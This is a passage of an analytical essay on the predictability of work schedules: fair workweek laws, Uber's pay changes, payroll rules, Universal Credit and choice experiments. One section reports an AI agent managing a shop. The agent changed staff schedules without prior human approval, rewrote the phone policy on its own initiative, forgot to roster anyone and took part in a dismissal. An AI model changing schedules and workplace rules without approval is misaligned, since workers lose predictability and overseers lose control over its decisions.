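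The researchers first had workers rate schedules to learn what made them good or bad. Workers liked consistent days and more days of work. They disliked very long shifts, weekly hours that varied, and closing one night then opening the next morning. The researchers then estimated that an employee with a poor schedule had a 5.10% chance of leaving in any two-week period if her colleagues had better schedules, and a 2.61% chance if theirs were poor too. If those rates held for a year, about 74% of the first group would leave, compared with 50% of the second.

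All of the employees worked front-of-house for the same restaurant group, so differences between employers or industries can't explain the gap, but favoritism could. Better schedules tended to go to employees who sold more per guest and were less likely to leave anyway. If your colleagues have better schedules than you, it may also mean that your manager doesn't value you, and you might leave for that reason even if you didn't mind the hours. A poor schedule is little evidence of her opinion of you when everyone has one.

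A separate randomized experiment avoids this problem because it used hypothetical schedules, which can't reflect a real manager's opinion. People who saw themselves at a disadvantage thought the arrangement less fair and were less inclined to stay. But the experiment measured intentions, not resignations, as Makhana Mornings' *A better shift for one employee changes the comparison for everyone* (2026) points out. A worker who needs the income may keep the job even if she resents her schedule.

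If workers quit because their schedules are worse than their coworkers', a program that minimized turnover could either improve the worst schedules or make everyone else's equally bad. Employers have some reason to avoid the second option, since better average schedules went with higher sales and tips in the restaurant records, although that may be because the best sellers got better shifts.

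## Evidence from laws on advance notice of schedules

Managers may give the worst shifts to people who are already struggling or about to leave, which makes surveys and staff records hard to interpret. Advance notice laws avoid much of this problem because they require notice for everyone at a company, whatever the manager thinks of them. San Francisco introduced the first US fair workweek law in 2015, and eight other cities and Oregon have followed. These laws also set a penalty for late changes, and employers can't alter the amount, so the laws are the closest thing to a real test of penalizing unpredictability.

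### What the laws require

Los Angeles has a fairly typical law, in force since April 2023. Kwon and Raman set out its rules in the appendix to *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, their study of retail chains in the city. Retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide must:

- post each week's schedule at least 14 days before the week begins
- pay extra for most changes after that ("predictability pay"), at one hour's pay for moving a shift or adding more than 15 minutes, and half pay for hours they cut or on-call shifts they don't use
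- get written consent for a shift that starts less than 10 hours after the last one ended, and pay time and a half for it
- offer extra hours to current employees before hiring anyone new
- keep schedules, change requests and consents for three years

After a worker complains, the employer has 15 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, it may owe the worker up to $500 per violation. It owes no predictability pay if the worker asked for the schedule change or volunteered to cover for an absent colleague, or if something like a power failure disrupted the business.

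### A penalty weight that legislators choose

Predictability pay has the same effect on a cost-minimizing scheduler as the penalty weight λ, because it adds a fixed sum to the employer's costs for each late change. It also compensates the worker, which an ordinary penalty term does not.

Suppose Ana's shop belongs to a chain in Philadelphia, where her $16 wage is legal and the law applies. The Shift Project lists the city's rates as one hour's pay for a change in timing and half pay for lost hours. If the shop cancels a five-hour shift the night before, Ana loses $80 in wages and the shop owes her $40. If it instead moves the shift from morning to evening, or adds a five-hour shift, it owes her $16 on top of her wages.

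These rates wouldn't stop the late changes in Ana's example, where the shop needs her for either 15 or 35 hours and its early forecast is right 70% of the time. Suppose the shop adds hours in five-hour shifts and she accepts them all:

| What the shop does | Weeks with late changes | Average predictability pay | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the early forecast and never changes it (Schedule B) | 0% | $0 | $496 |
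| Posts the early forecast and corrects it the night before | 30% | $33.60 | $433.60 |
| Always posts 15 hours and adds 20 in busy weeks | 50% | $32 | $432 |

Each hour the shop corrects saves it $16 in idle wages or lost profit. Under the law, it owes only $8 for a canceled hour and $3.20 for an hour in an added shift, so it keeps making corrections. Because adding an hour costs less than canceling one, it is also slightly cheaper to post too few hours and add more later. If the rate for added hours were also $8, the second strategy would cost $48 in predictability pay and the third $80, and the shop would have a reason to post the hours it actually expects to need.

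The same rates prevent more late changes where the shop has a cheap alternative. In the earlier roster-repair example, a charge of $16 per change reduced late changes from eight to three. We should therefore expect these laws to increase notice and prevent some late changes, but not all of them.

In Los Angeles, an employer owes as much for changing a schedule 13 days ahead as for changing it the night before, although in the surveys nearly all the benefit of notice came in the first week or so. In Chicago, by contrast, an employer that cancels a shift owes one hour's pay, or half the pay for the lost hours if it gives less than 24 hours' notice. Cancelling a five-hour shift late costs the employer two and a half times as much as cancelling it earlier.

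#### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Directive 2019/1152, which member states had to put into national law by August 2022, protects workers whose hours are mostly unpredictable. They can refuse work that falls outside days and hours set in advance or that comes without reasonable notice. They are also entitled to compensation if the employer cancels agreed work after a reasonable deadline. Each country decides what counts as reasonable.

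Britain's Employment Rights Act became law in December 2025. It gives people on zero-hours and low-hours contracts the right to be offered guaranteed hours that reflect what they regularly work. It also requires employers to give reasonable notice of shifts and to compensate workers for cancelling, moving or shortening a shift at short notice. The government plans to start these rights in 2027 and to set the notice periods and payment amounts in regulations.

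### Five laws and 87,000 workers

The broadest evaluation, *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), covers laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia. The researchers surveyed more than 87,000 hourly workers at 217 large retail and food-service companies between 2017 and 2023, recruiting them through Facebook and Instagram.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose the share of workers with two weeks' notice rises by 15 points where a law takes effect and by 2 points elsewhere. The share would probably have risen by 2 points without the law, so the law's estimated effect is 13 points.

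Because the five laws began at different times between 2017 and 2021, the older method of running a single regression on everyone can weight the places in ways that are hard to interpret. Schneider and colleagues instead built a separate comparison for each law, with its own "before" and "after", and used only places that never adopted such a law as controls. They then stacked the five data sets and gave each law equal weight. A worker in Boston can serve as a control for several laws. They also compared people at the same employer, so a change in which companies the respondents worked for shouldn't distort the results.

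| In covered jobs | Before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points |
| Clopening shift | 45% | −8 points |
| Late change to a shift's timing or length | 65% | −7 points |
| Canceled shift | 15% | no clear change |
| On-call shift | 24% | no clear change |

The result for notice is robust. It barely changed when the researchers used different weights or matched workers on age, education and other traits, and a different standard estimator gave 12 points. The result for late changes is less certain, because it disappeared under that estimator. But the survey asked only whether each problem had happened in the past month. Someone whose shifts used to change eight times a month and now change twice would give the same answer both times, so the laws may have prevented more changes than the table shows.

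The method assumes that covered and uncovered workers would have followed the same trend without a law. The researchers had only one round of surveys before Seattle's law and two before New York's, too few to check this assumption properly.

#### Why New York did better

The effect on notice ranged from about 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York, and the effect on clopenings from 2 points in Chicago to 15 in New York. The laws are similar and the companies are large chains everywhere, so Schneider and colleagues suspect that enforcement explains much of the difference. They cite two New York settlements, one with Chipotle for $20 million in 2022 and one with Starbucks for $38 million in 2025.

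This is plausible, but the settlements themselves can't be the reason. Each comparison includes only the six survey rounds after a law began, about three years, so the New York data stop around the end of 2020. At most, the settlements are signs that the agency was already active by then.

The pandemic is another possible explanation. Chicago's law took effect in July 2020, and the city delayed some enforcement. Late changes and cancellations even rose slightly there. Philadelphia's law also began in 2020. Kwon and Raman dropped both cities from their own study after reviewers objected that the pandemic would confuse the results. The same objection applies to two of the five laws in the 13-point average.

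### Sleep and hardship in Seattle

In an earlier study, *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) examined how Seattle's law affected workers' schedules and, in turn, their wellbeing. They surveyed 754 covered workers before the law and smaller or similar numbers in each of the next two years, and compared these workers with others at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas.

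The share of workers with less than two weeks' notice fell 11 points from 57% in Seattle and stayed at 55% elsewhere. Late changes without extra pay fell 19 points in Seattle and 6 points elsewhere, so 13 points of Seattle's drop are attributable to the law. But more than 40% of covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice two years later.

The share of workers who slept well rose by 11 percentage points, the share who were happy rose by 7, and the share with a material hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills fell by 10. Psychological distress did not clearly change, even though it had some of the strongest links with bad schedules in the surveys. Either those links were partly due to something other than schedules, or the law changed schedules too little to affect distress.

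Harknett and colleagues also used the law to estimate what would happen if all six of the scheduling problems they measured disappeared. The share of workers with good sleep would rise from 31% to 80%, and the share in hardship would fall from 64% to 19%. These figures are hard to believe because they extrapolate from removing half a problem per worker, the law's average effect, to removing three. They imply that removing one problem raises the share of workers with good sleep by about 16 percentage points. That is twice the largest figure in the earlier surveys, whose figures were probably too high already.

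The calculation also works only if the law helped workers solely by making their schedules more predictable. But the law also requires predictability pay, and an extra $40 may make it easier for a worker to buy food even if her schedule is no more predictable. The law probably improved workers' sleep and finances in Seattle, but its results shouldn't be used to estimate the value of a day of notice.

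### Employers' own records in Los Angeles

Kwon and Raman's study used records from the scheduling software of seven retail chains, so it did not depend on people's memories as surveys do. It measured notice from the last time a manager edited each shift. After the Los Angeles law, notice rose by an average of 1.31 days per shift, and the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%.

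The Shift Project surveyed retail workers in the same city and found that the share with less than two weeks' notice fell by 18 percentage points. The employers' records showed a similar fall of 15 points, although in the share of shifts rather than workers. The survey and the records therefore both support the effect on notice.

In the survey, the share of workers who had done a clopening in the past month fell by 32 points, but the records showed no clear change. The survey counts workers with at least one clopening, while the records measure the share of back-to-back shifts with under 10 hours' rest between them. That difference could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. A 32-point fall means at least 32 fewer clopenings a month for every 100 workers. If each works about 16 shifts a month, the share of short rests should fall by around 2 points, and the records are precise enough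 to rule out a fall of more than about 1 point.

The source of the data is a more likely explanation. The survey's estimates for Los Angeles are imprecise because it reached few covered workers, and they may have worked for different chains. Relying on the 32 points would be unwise.

The city's minimum wage rose to $16.78 three months after the law took effect, which could also have changed how managers scheduled. Kwon and Raman checked this by looking at the previous year's increase, which had no clear effect on notice. (Farkas found that large minimum-wage increases made hours less predictable, but in small businesses, and he measured the gap between scheduled and worked hours instead of notice.)

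### Who gets the extra pay

A price affects an employer's choices only if the employer expects to pay it. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025), in *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?*, asked 1,781 retail and food-service workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York what happened the last time a manager changed their schedule:

| Share who got extra or partial pay | Covered by a law | Just outside the city |
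|---|---|---|
| Manager added or moved a shift | 60% | 38% |
| Manager extended a shift | 59% | 41% |
| Shifts too close together | 63% | 50% |
| Manager canceled a shift | 72% | 70% |
| Manager sent them home early | 32% | 31% |

If Ana's manager sends her home two hours early, Philadelphia's law entitles her to $16. If the shop pays only 32% of the time, as in this sample, sending her home costs it about $5 on average. That is much too little to make anyone plan more carefully, which fits the lack of any clear effect on cancellations in the five-law study.

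The answers contain a good deal of error. Outside the cities, 70% of workers said they were paid for canceled shifts, which is odd because no fair workweek law required it, and 85% believed that a law gave them at least one of these rights. Some may have been describing their employer's own policy, or overtime.

#### A conflict over New York

Lambert and colleagues found a clear effect on notice only in Seattle, where covered workers were over 20 percentage points more likely to have the required notice. In New York fast food, the gap between covered and uncovered workers was under 5 points, and only 31% of covered workers had two weeks' notice. This conflicts with the five-law study, in which New York had the largest effect.

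The studies use different comparison groups. Lambert and colleagues had no data from before the laws, so they could only compare workers inside each city with workers nearby. This comparison understates the law's effect if, for example, a chain also applies New York's rules in its suburban restaurants. The Seattle researchers did find smaller effects when they compared the city's workers with others nearby.

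But spillover can't explain why so few covered workers in New York had two weeks' notice. The reason could be sampling, since only about a third of respondents across the three cities worked in food service, or compliance may have slipped after 2020. Until someone resolves this, New York is weaker evidence for strong enforcement than the 25-point figure suggests.

New York's separate law for shops requires only 72 hours' notice. In the sample, 91% of covered shop workers got that much, but so did 87.5% of shop workers outside the city, which suggests the law changed very little because most employers already met its requirement. Only 31% of the covered workers had two weeks' notice, compared with 71% of shop workers in Seattle.

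#### Saying no

Fair workweek laws also let workers refuse late additions to their schedules. Among people whose managers had asked them to work extra or different hours, 51% of covered workers had refused at least once in three months, compared with 44% of others. However, 85% of covered workers who refused reported a bad consequence, such as fewer hours or worse shifts in later weeks, compared with 76% of workers who refused outside the cities with these laws.

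This weakens the case for a constraint that workers can waive. Ana can formally refuse a late shift, but if she would lose hours the next week for refusing, her consent isn't evidence that $16 was enough. Los Angeles also exempts employers from paying for changes that employees initiate, so managers gain by describing their own requests as voluntary. Kwon and Raman couldn't tell from the records how often this happened. In Oregon, Petrucci and colleagues interviewed 98 workers and concluded that the state's law was broadly ineffective, partly because employers exploited such ambiguities.

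### Did employers cut hours or hiring?

Business groups have opposed these laws, arguing that they will hurt the people they are meant to help. When Colorado considered one, the state's restaurant association reported that 92% of restaurants would probably cut employees' hours. The argument makes sense in theory, because if late changes are expensive, a manager may schedule fewer hours to begin with, hire fewer people, or stop offering extra shifts.

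The five-law study estimated that workers lost 0.37 hours a week, which could easily be due to chance. But its margin of error includes a cut of up to 1.8 hours, which would be $29 a week at Ana's wage. The Los Angeles records are more reassuring because they are more precise. They show no fall in scheduled time and make a cut of more than about 2% unlikely. In Emeryville, a small Californian city, Ananat and colleagues found that covered parents worked fewer days but longer shifts, with no clear change in total hours.

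Yelowitz (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Shift Project's review, he found that four laws raised part-time work by 9 points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. He used a government survey that doesn't identify employers, so he had to guess who was covered based on workers' industry and where they lived. This is a weakness, but random errors in those guesses usually hide an effect rather than create one. His choice of outcome may matter more. A worker who drops from 36 hours to 34 becomes part-time, so a small change in hours can produce a large change in part-time work. Something else that affected shops and restaurants in those places could also explain the increase.

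The evidence on jobs is mostly reassuring too. Pickens and Sojourner (2025) compared fast-food employment in New York with a weighted mix of other industries and counties, and found no effect. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* explains why their model predicts this. A charge for cutting shifts encourages employers to schedule fewer people, while a charge for adding shifts encourages them to schedule more, and the two effects roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out in the Philadelphia example because cutting an hour costs more than adding one.

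A law that employers ignored would also have no effect on employment. If notice in New York did rise by 25 points, employers there changed their schedules without cutting jobs. But the law may have led to no job cuts because it changed little, if Lambert and colleagues are right.

Gruber's 2026 study of Oregon also found no overall effect on employment or hours, but in some of her models both rose for men and fell for women. The Shift Project mentions two possible reasons: managers may consider men easier to schedule under the law, or men may put up with more illegal late changes. The difference between men and women deserves more attention than the overall result, because women with children are among the people who most need notice. However, Gruber's data couldn't fully separate covered workers from salaried ones, and none of the other studies here has replicated the difference.

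In the earlier version of their study, Kwon and Raman found a 12% drop in hiring in Philadelphia, though during the pandemic, and no drop in Los Angeles. In the three-city survey, 57% of covered workers reported recent hiring at their workplace, compared with 65% of others. That might mean fewer jobs, lower turnover, or employers offering hours to current staff first, as the laws intend. In the same survey, 87% of covered workers had been asked to work extra or different hours, slightly more than elsewhere, so there is no sign that managers stopped offering extra shifts.

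### How managers responded

The Los Angeles records, unlike the surveys, offer evidence of where the extra notice came from. All seven chains used the same commercial AI scheduling tool, which drafts rosters three to four weeks ahead for managers to edit. None of the chains changed its forecasting, its algorithm or how far ahead it planned because of the law, and the software's objective still had no term for late changes. Kwon and Raman conclude that the extra notice came from managers. The improvement began in the second month and leveled off after about 15 months, so managers seem to have adjusted gradually.

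The records don't show whether managers avoided late changes, paid for them or broke the law. Part-time workers gained less notice than full-time workers. This may be because stores rely on part-timers to cover changes in demand, or because part-timers are less able to refuse shifts that are nominally voluntary.

The law had no clear effect on how much workers' weekly hours, shift lengths or start times varied. Employers owe predictability pay for changing a posted roster, so a shop pays nothing extra for a roster that swings between 15 and 35 hours a week if it posts it on time. The law moved schedules some way from C toward B, but not toward A. Since 2021, New York's fast-food law has also required regular schedules and barred employers from cutting a worker's hours by more than 15% without her consent or a genuine economic reason. The New York data in the five-law study end at about the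 time that rule began, so they can't show whether it made hours steadier.

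## Reports from deployed algorithmic managers

Fair workweek laws mostly cover hourly staff at large chains. They rarely help ride-hailing drivers, benefit claimants or people who work in three-person shops, although software may set their income or hours too. Most of the evidence about these people comes from reports on particular systems. The reports vary a lot in quality, and in several of them the software disrupted people's plans for no gain.

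### Uber's new pay formula

Uber used to calculate a British driver's pay from the distance and duration of each trip, and kept a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the UK. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it doesn't disclose.

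In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change using Uber's own records. Data protection law entitles drivers to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange requested this data for 258 drivers and obtained records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after |
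|---|---|---|
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The first figure fell by 14% and the second by 3%, so most of the loss came from longer waits. The two rows imply that drivers were busy for about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% after it. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so it can keep drivers available for free, as Ana's shop can with her under Schedule C. One driver told the researchers that it costs Uber nothing to have everyone on the road at once.

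Uber also began to vary its share of the fare. Drivers still received 75% on average, but they got between 50% and 60% on many trips and more than the passenger paid on some. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

#### Did pay become harder to predict?

The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict drivers' pay for trips in a later year. The model's inputs were over 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

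| Year of the trips | Trained on the same year | Trained on the year before | Trained on two years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.92 | −0.05 | 0.78 |
| 2021 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 2022 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 2023 | 0.86 | −54.02 | −20.14 |
| 2024 | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.22 |

Experience from 2022 was useless for predicting pay in 2023, but experience from 2023 worked very well for predicting pay in 2024. This looks like a one-time change in the pay rules. Drivers lost what they had learned about which trips paid well, and with it some of the foresight that Donoghue's condition requires. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may be able to relearn which trips pay well if Uber leaves the formula alone.

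Even the break may be smaller than it looks. A score of −54 means that the squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average, which would be strange for any change in pay. The researchers write that data from before 2022 predicted 2023 and 2024 consistently poorly, but they also report scores of 0.79 for a model trained on 2017 and tested on 2023, and 0.83 for one trained on 2019 and tested on 2024. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, those models should have failed too. A change in Uber's record-keeping could partly explain the poor results. The field that held the passenger's fare changed meaning in February 2022 and changed back a year later, and any model that used it would have made large errors in between.

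The test also gives the model the distance and duration of a completed trip. A driver deciding on Thursday whether to work on Saturday night doesn't know which trips he'll get or how long he'll wait between them. His uncertainty about Saturday's income corresponds to Var(H | I) for Ana, and the study doesn't measure it.

The findings on pay and waiting are more solid, but the researchers say they can't attribute them to dynamic pricing alone, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed in the same period. The drivers were also volunteers, and people who sign up with an advocacy group may have had more trouble with Uber than its other 100,000 or so UK drivers.

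### Gig workers in India, and payroll software

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 Indian gig workers in ride-hailing, delivery and home services, and 21 other people involved in the industry. It describes platforms that change pay rates unilaterally, obscure how they calculate earnings, and impose penalties that can wipe out a week's income, sometimes for delays caused by traffic. Many workers thought that people, not software, ultimately made these decisions. The workers may be partly right, since someone at the company presumably chooses the rates.

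Sixteen interviews can show that these problems exist but not how many workers have them. The study recommends that platforms explain how their systems work, let a person review serious decisions, and involve workers in designing and auditing the app. It also calls for a public catalogue of harmful designs, such as hidden pay, and helpful ones, such as stable scheduling.

Most of these proposals would make decisions easier to understand or appeal but, as Donoghue pointed out, workers need to know about decisions beforehand. Two weeks' warning of a rate cut would help a courier pay the rent more than a clear explanation the day after. Stable scheduling is the proposal closest to a predictability penalty, although the catalogue would only publicly identify offenders.

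Software can make pay fluctuate at conventional employers too. In the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), Wilneida Negrón argues that regulators should concentrate on payroll and timekeeping systems, where data turns into earnings:

1. Timekeeping and monitoring tools record when people clock in, take breaks or change shifts.
2. Payroll software combines these records and links them to pay rules.
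3. A rule, threshold or model then edits someone's hours, makes a deduction or decides who qualifies for a bonus.
4. The result shows up in the worker's pay.

The third step matters because a threshold can magnify the effect of a small schedule change. Suppose Ana gets a $40 bonus in any week when she works at least 25 hours. If her manager sends her home an hour early on Saturday and that puts her below 25, she loses $16 in wages and the $40 bonus. A scheduling program that adds a penalty of λ for each changed hour would count this as one hour, because the bonus rule is in a different program.

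Negrón wants employers to keep a record of which data and which rule affected someone's pay, what changed and who approved it. The memo is a policy argument and contains no new data, so it can't show how often thresholds like Ana's cause trouble.

### An AI agent as shop manager

In the spring of 2026, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a shop lease, a corporate credit card and $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

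The AI managing a San Francisco store got it ready for opening day but forgot to schedule anyone to work, according to SFist (2026). Metodo Viral's *An AI Opened a Physical Store, Hired Employees, and Panicked*, a less reliable source, puts the lapse on the Saturday after the store opened. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions early problems with employees' schedules but doesn't give a day. Either way, someone probably got a very late request to come in.

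*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists changes to employee schedules among the decisions the agent made that week without prior human approval. It is unclear how much notice the employees got.

#### The forgotten handbook

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts over a period of weeks. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the lab says the employee handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

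A member of the lab's staff eventually told Luna to find the handbook and review the employee's record. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna recommended a formal warning, the lab replied that the employee had already had warnings, and Luna agreed to dismissal after more prompting. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna therefore played a smaller part in the dismissal than "AI fires human" suggests.

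Accounts differ on how predictable this was for the employee. Stan reports that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. But according to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Time* magazine's story, other employees recalled Luna telling staff not to worry too much about being late. If both are true, Luna told staff to relax about a written rule and then suddenly decided to apply it. Trafford Council's sudden enforcement of its care policy was similar. The employee's complaint would be much weaker than the carer's, though, since anyone who is late for three-quarters of their shifts and has had warnings should expect consequences.

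Luna could also change rules deliberately. Moneywise reports that after Luna saw an employee using a smartphone during a slow period, it rewrote the handbook to restrict phones during working hours. This is closer to what an optimizer does, because an idle employee is spare capacity the shop is paying for.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, handles hiring and inventory. Mona's best-known mistakes are in purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Ordering too many eggs costs the café some money, but a mistake in the roster can make an employee lose her Saturday off.

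#### Why a penalty wouldn't fix forgetting

Under Schedule C, the shop gains $96 a week by deciding late, but it gained nothing from Luna's missing roster because it couldn't sell anything without staff. Either would inconvenience Ana equally, but a penalty term changes only what a program chooses, and Luna didn't choose to leave the shop empty.

Suppose Ana's program has a high penalty on unpredictability and picks Schedule B, but in 5% of weeks it loses the roster and has to tell her at the last minute whether she'll work 15 hours or 35. In those weeks her best possible forecast is off by 10 hours, so the lapses add half an hour of unpredictability to her average week, whether λ is $12 or $1,000.

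The exception is a program that accounts for its own tendency to lose rosters and can pay $3 a week for someone to check them. The penalty then makes the check worthwhile once λ exceeds $6 an hour. But this requires a good estimate of its own error rate, which Luna may not have, since a person had to remind it that the handbook existed.

Predictability pay suits this problem better because the employer generally owes it whether a late change was deliberate or accidental. A shop that keeps paying for lost rosters has a reason to buy better software or hire a human supervisor.

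Forgetting should become rarer as AI improves. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the shop's tablet identified Luna as running on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. But a stronger model with an objective that ignores notice would be better at finding Schedule C, so early mistakes like Luna's are a poor guide to the harm a capable AI manager might do.

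Andon Labs' experiments can provide little evidence about that harm. The lab formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so Luna could not easily cut their incomes in a slow week. The guarantee sensibly protects the staff, but it also removes the temptation that matters most in Ana's case.

### Universal Credit and the moving payday

A fixed rule in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, caused large swings in some people's payments. The system recalculates each claimant's benefit every month, based on the wages she received in that month's "assessment period". The period starts on the same date each month, set by when she first claimed.

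Suppose a single parent earns £1,000 a month, payable on the 30th, and her assessment periods also begin on the 30th. When the 30th falls on a Sunday, her employer pays her on Friday the 28th. That puts two paydays in one period and none in the next.

In an example with invented figures, she gets £1,200 of benefit if she earns nothing. The first £300 of her monthly earnings, called a work allowance, doesn't reduce the benefit, and each pound above that reduces it by 60p.

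| | Wages counted | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal periods | £1,000, then £1,000 | £780, then £780 |
| Payday moves | £2,000, then £0 | £180, then £1,200 |

Her wages haven't changed, but because they arrived two days early, her benefit swings by £1,020. She also loses £180 in total, because she has no earnings in the second period to set the work allowance against.

Four working single parents challenged the method and won in the Divisional Court (2019), but the government appealed. In June 2020, the Court of Appeal declared the method irrational and unlawful for monthly-paid employees whose claims had begun on or around their normal payday (*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, 2020). Meers calls the problem an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design (*Fatally upsetting the computer*).

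The system had no objective to which anyone could add λ, so it was not trading claimants' stability for savings. The remedy was a different rule. That October, the government introduced legislation to let officials move a payment of earnings into another assessment period, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

The case also shows a gap in the penalty on unpredictability. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead and the rule was fixed, so a claimant who understood both could have forecast every swing exactly. If the penalty measures surprise against the best forecast she could have made, it is zero. But few parents would have made that forecast, and one who did would still have had to live through the £180 month. A penalty on variability would count these swings, as would one based on what claimants actually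 expect.

### How common these failures are

Successes, such as an AI manager posting every roster three weeks ahead, rarely become news or reach a court, so reports like these can't show how often automated managers fail. Andon Labs itself called the dismissal "a single event". Ministers said in another answer published by Parallel Parliament that the Universal Credit judgment affected a "small minority" of claimants. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a monthly salary combined with an unlucky claim date sounds fairly unusual.

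Nobody ran the shop with a human manager, so it is also hard to tell what a person would have done in the software's place. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have fired the late employee much sooner, which is plausible. Employees' opinions conflict, so they don't settle the question either. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was the easiest job he had ever had and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity", while workers quoted in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

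The Gap stores often departed from their posted schedules, which suggests that human managers set a low standard for predictability. With Universal Credit, a caseworker would probably have noticed that the same salary had counted twice, but might have had no power to correct it until the regulations changed. Andon Labs could get a much better comparison of AI and human managers in shops by having Luna and a human manager write the roster in alternate months and counting how often each changed it late.

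### Steadier companies and their workers

Studying many companies avoids the problem of unrepresentative cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) used detailed employer-employee data and found that companies that invested more in AI had larger falls in the volatility of their sales, earnings and cash flows.

This could be good for workers. If AI helps a shop predict demand, it can give earlier notice without losing sales. But a company can also steady its earnings by making its wage bill follow its sales. Suppose Ana's shop takes in $32 for each hour of work it needs from her, and compare paying her for 35 hours every week with Schedule C:

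| | Slow week | Busy week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales under either arrangement | $480 | $1,120 | $640 |
| Left after wages, if Ana always gets 35 hours' pay | −$80 | $560 | $640 |
| Left after wages, under Schedule C | $240 | $560 | $320 |
| Ana's pay under Schedule C | $240 | $560 | $320 |

Schedule C moves half of the swing in the shop's earnings into Ana's pay. An analyst who saw only the shop's accounts would conclude that its performance had become more stable.

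Moving risk onto Ana steadies what the shop keeps but not its sales, which swing by $640 under both arrangements. But Babina and colleagues found that sales became steadier too, so a shift of risk to workers can't be the whole explanation. It could still account for some of the fall in the volatility of earnings and cash flow. The results also compare companies that chose to invest in AI with companies that invested less, and the first group may have been becoming steadier for other reasons.

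Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the variance moved to workers. The paper's outcomes all come from company accounts, and Ganong and colleagues studied the instability of workers' pay without connecting it to employers' use of AI. A study that combined the two kinds of data could check whether monthly pay became more or less steady after companies invested. It would have to look at hourly and salaried staff separately, because a company can't easily cut a salary in a slow week. Payroll records alone would not show the harm that late notice does to workers.

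## Measuring how much people value predictability

Payroll records show how much an employer saves by making a late change but not how much the change burdens the worker, so a good value for λ has to come from workers. Because few of them will have put a dollar figure on advance notice, economists ask people to choose between jobs instead. Some researchers also involve workers in designing the scheduling rules.

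### How choices reveal a price

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between jobs that differ in pay and in other ways. Suppose two jobs differ only in their hourly pay w and in whether notice is short (s = 1) or long (s = 0). The researcher assumes that each job's value to a worker is

V = a·w − b·s,

plus a random part for everything the researcher can't observe. The worker picks the job with the higher total. Under the usual assumption about the random part, the chance that she picks job 1 over job 2 is

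P = 1/(1 + e^(V₂ − V₁)).

A computer finds the a and b that best fit people's choices, and b/a is the price of short notice. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the price is $2 an hour. Half of people then choose the short-notice job when it pays $2 an hour more, and 73% choose it when it pays $4 an hour more.

### A choice inside a job application

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, presented applicants with such a choice during a real hiring process. They advertised in 68 US metropolitan areas for telephone interviewers at a national call center. Applicants saw two positions and indicated which one they preferred. The main comparisons paired a standard job, 9 to 5 on Monday to Friday at a downtown office, with one of five alternatives. The better-paid position offered $16 or $19 an hour, and the other paid up to $5 less, with the gap set at random.

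| Alternative to the standard job | Average value to applicants, per hour |
|---|---|
| Worker chooses the days and times of 40 hours | $0.48 |
| Worker chooses how many hours to work, up to 40 | −$0.22 |
| Worker may work from home | $1.33 |
| All three of these freedoms | $1.17 |
| Employer sets the hours, which vary from week to week | −$3.41 |

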